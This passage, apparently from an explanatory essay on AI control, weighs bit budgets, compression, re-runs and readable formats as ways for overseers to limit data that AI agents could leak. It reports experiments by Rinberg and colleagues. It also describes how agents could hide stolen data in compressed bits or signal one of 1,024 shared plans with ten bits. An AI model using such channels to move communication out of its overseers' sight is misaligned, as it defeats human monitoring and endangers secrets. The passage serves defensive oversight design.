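| No compression | 1 day | 2.4 hours |
| Prediction by a weaker model | 5 days | 12 hours |
| The same, with an adapter for each topic | 10 days | 1 day |
| Succinct rewriting, then compression | 20 days | 2 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 250 days | 25 days |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the middle ones come from ordinary chats and the last two from mathematics and programming problems. The adapter column is less reassuring than the first, because even the best method that works today protects the adapter for only two days.

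This compression doesn't reveal payloads, and an attacker could fill every compressed bit with stolen data. It helps only because honest replies need fewer bits. At 9% of the original size, a token still takes about 1.5 bits, many times what remains after a re-run with a known seed. But a cap is simpler to run because it requires only a trustworthy meter, and a company can use both a cap and re-runs.

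The last row of the table comes from a method based on the game Twenty Questions. A small model, Claude Haiku, attempts a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. A larger model, Claude Opus, answers them, and Haiku tries again. Both sides can run Haiku to generate the questions, so only the ten answers have to leave the protected area. Of the problems that Haiku had failed and Opus had solved, Haiku then solved between 23% and 72% on the easier benchmarks and between 7% and 38% on harder ones.

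Most of the improvement in those figures came from asking the questions rather than from the ten bits Opus supplied. When Haiku answered its own questions, with no bits from Opus, it solved 19% to 67% of the same problems on the easier benchmarks and 7% to 36% on the harder ones. Across the eight tests, Opus's answers changed the result by −4 to +9 percentage points. Opus could also see the correct solution while answering. According to the post, the method isn't ready for use, so the 250 days are hypothetical.

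Even so, the experiment points to a weakness in any budget measured in bits, because two parties that share a model need to send only the difference between what the model would already produce and what they mean. Rinberg and colleagues warn that a thief could use the same methods to get more information out of each bit. Agents that are copies of one model already share a great deal. If they also share a list of 1,024 prepared plans, one agent can tell another which plan to use with only ten bits.

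### Dense formats or readable ones?

An overseer who sets a budget also has to decide which formats to allow. Compressing finished text sent between agents does not weaken monitoring, since an overseer with the decoder can recover the exact text and apply every check to it. But it saves only network capacity, because the sender still has to write all the tokens and the receiver still has to read them.

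Savings in tokens require a shorter message. In the tests by Rinberg and colleagues, succinct rewrites were about a quarter as long as the originals. But the model wrote the long answer first, so its work increased by about a quarter, and only the receiver and the network benefited. Agents that exchange internal states can also save the sender's time. In the July 2026 experiment, such agents finished tasks four times faster. Neither result shows what a company would save on its agents' everyday messages, which may contain less padding than the solution to a mathematics problem.

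The strongest argument for dense formats is that they leave less room for hidden data. The average answer to a competition mathematics problem had 1,083 tokens. By the compression figures above, it takes about 1,300 bits, while its shorter rewrite takes about 700, so an overseer who sets a hard cap on bits could almost halve it. If a re-run leaves room for 0.005 hidden bits per token, the long answer could hide about five bits and the short one between one and two. Requiring readable text also does little to stop a payload hidden in ordinary wording. Counting bits and re-running work almost as well when the overseer allows shorthand, though vectors would need coarse rounding first.

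A budget doesn't measure what the permitted bits mean. A request to delete the backups would fit within any reasonable cap, but an overseer who can read it can stop it. Many failures involve no hiding, such as a wrong file path or a plan that an agent states openly. Readable messages let people find these failures and reconstruct what happened after an accident. Paraphrasers and sentinels also work better on ordinary language than on private shorthand. Even in English, succinct text gives an overseer less to work with. Rinberg and colleagues found that their rewrites were harder to predict per character because they dropped predictable phrases such as "Therefore". They add that errors introduced by a rewrite can compound in later tasks, and that favouring compressible answers may penalise explanations that are long for a good reason.

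A fixed format avoids much of this conflict when the overseer knows the possible answers in advance, as with the incident routes. Its messages are short, and a person can still look up what each one means. But agents can't add explanations, so the format suits routine reports better than open-ended discussion.

The choice should depend mainly on what the agents could leak. If the only thing worth stealing is very large, such as a model's weights, a cap protects it, and dense messages strengthen that protection. If the agents can read keys, passwords or medical records, no practical cap will protect these, so the overseer should use fixed formats where possible and readable text for the rest, and give such secrets to as few agents as possible. Rinberg and colleagues propose sorting by capability instead, with the strictest limits on the most capable models and a weaker model to write the full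 replies. They concede that this adds little if every model above a certain size is extremely dangerous. Sorting by capability would also put a weak agent that holds the company's passwords under a looser limit than a strong one that holds nothing secret.
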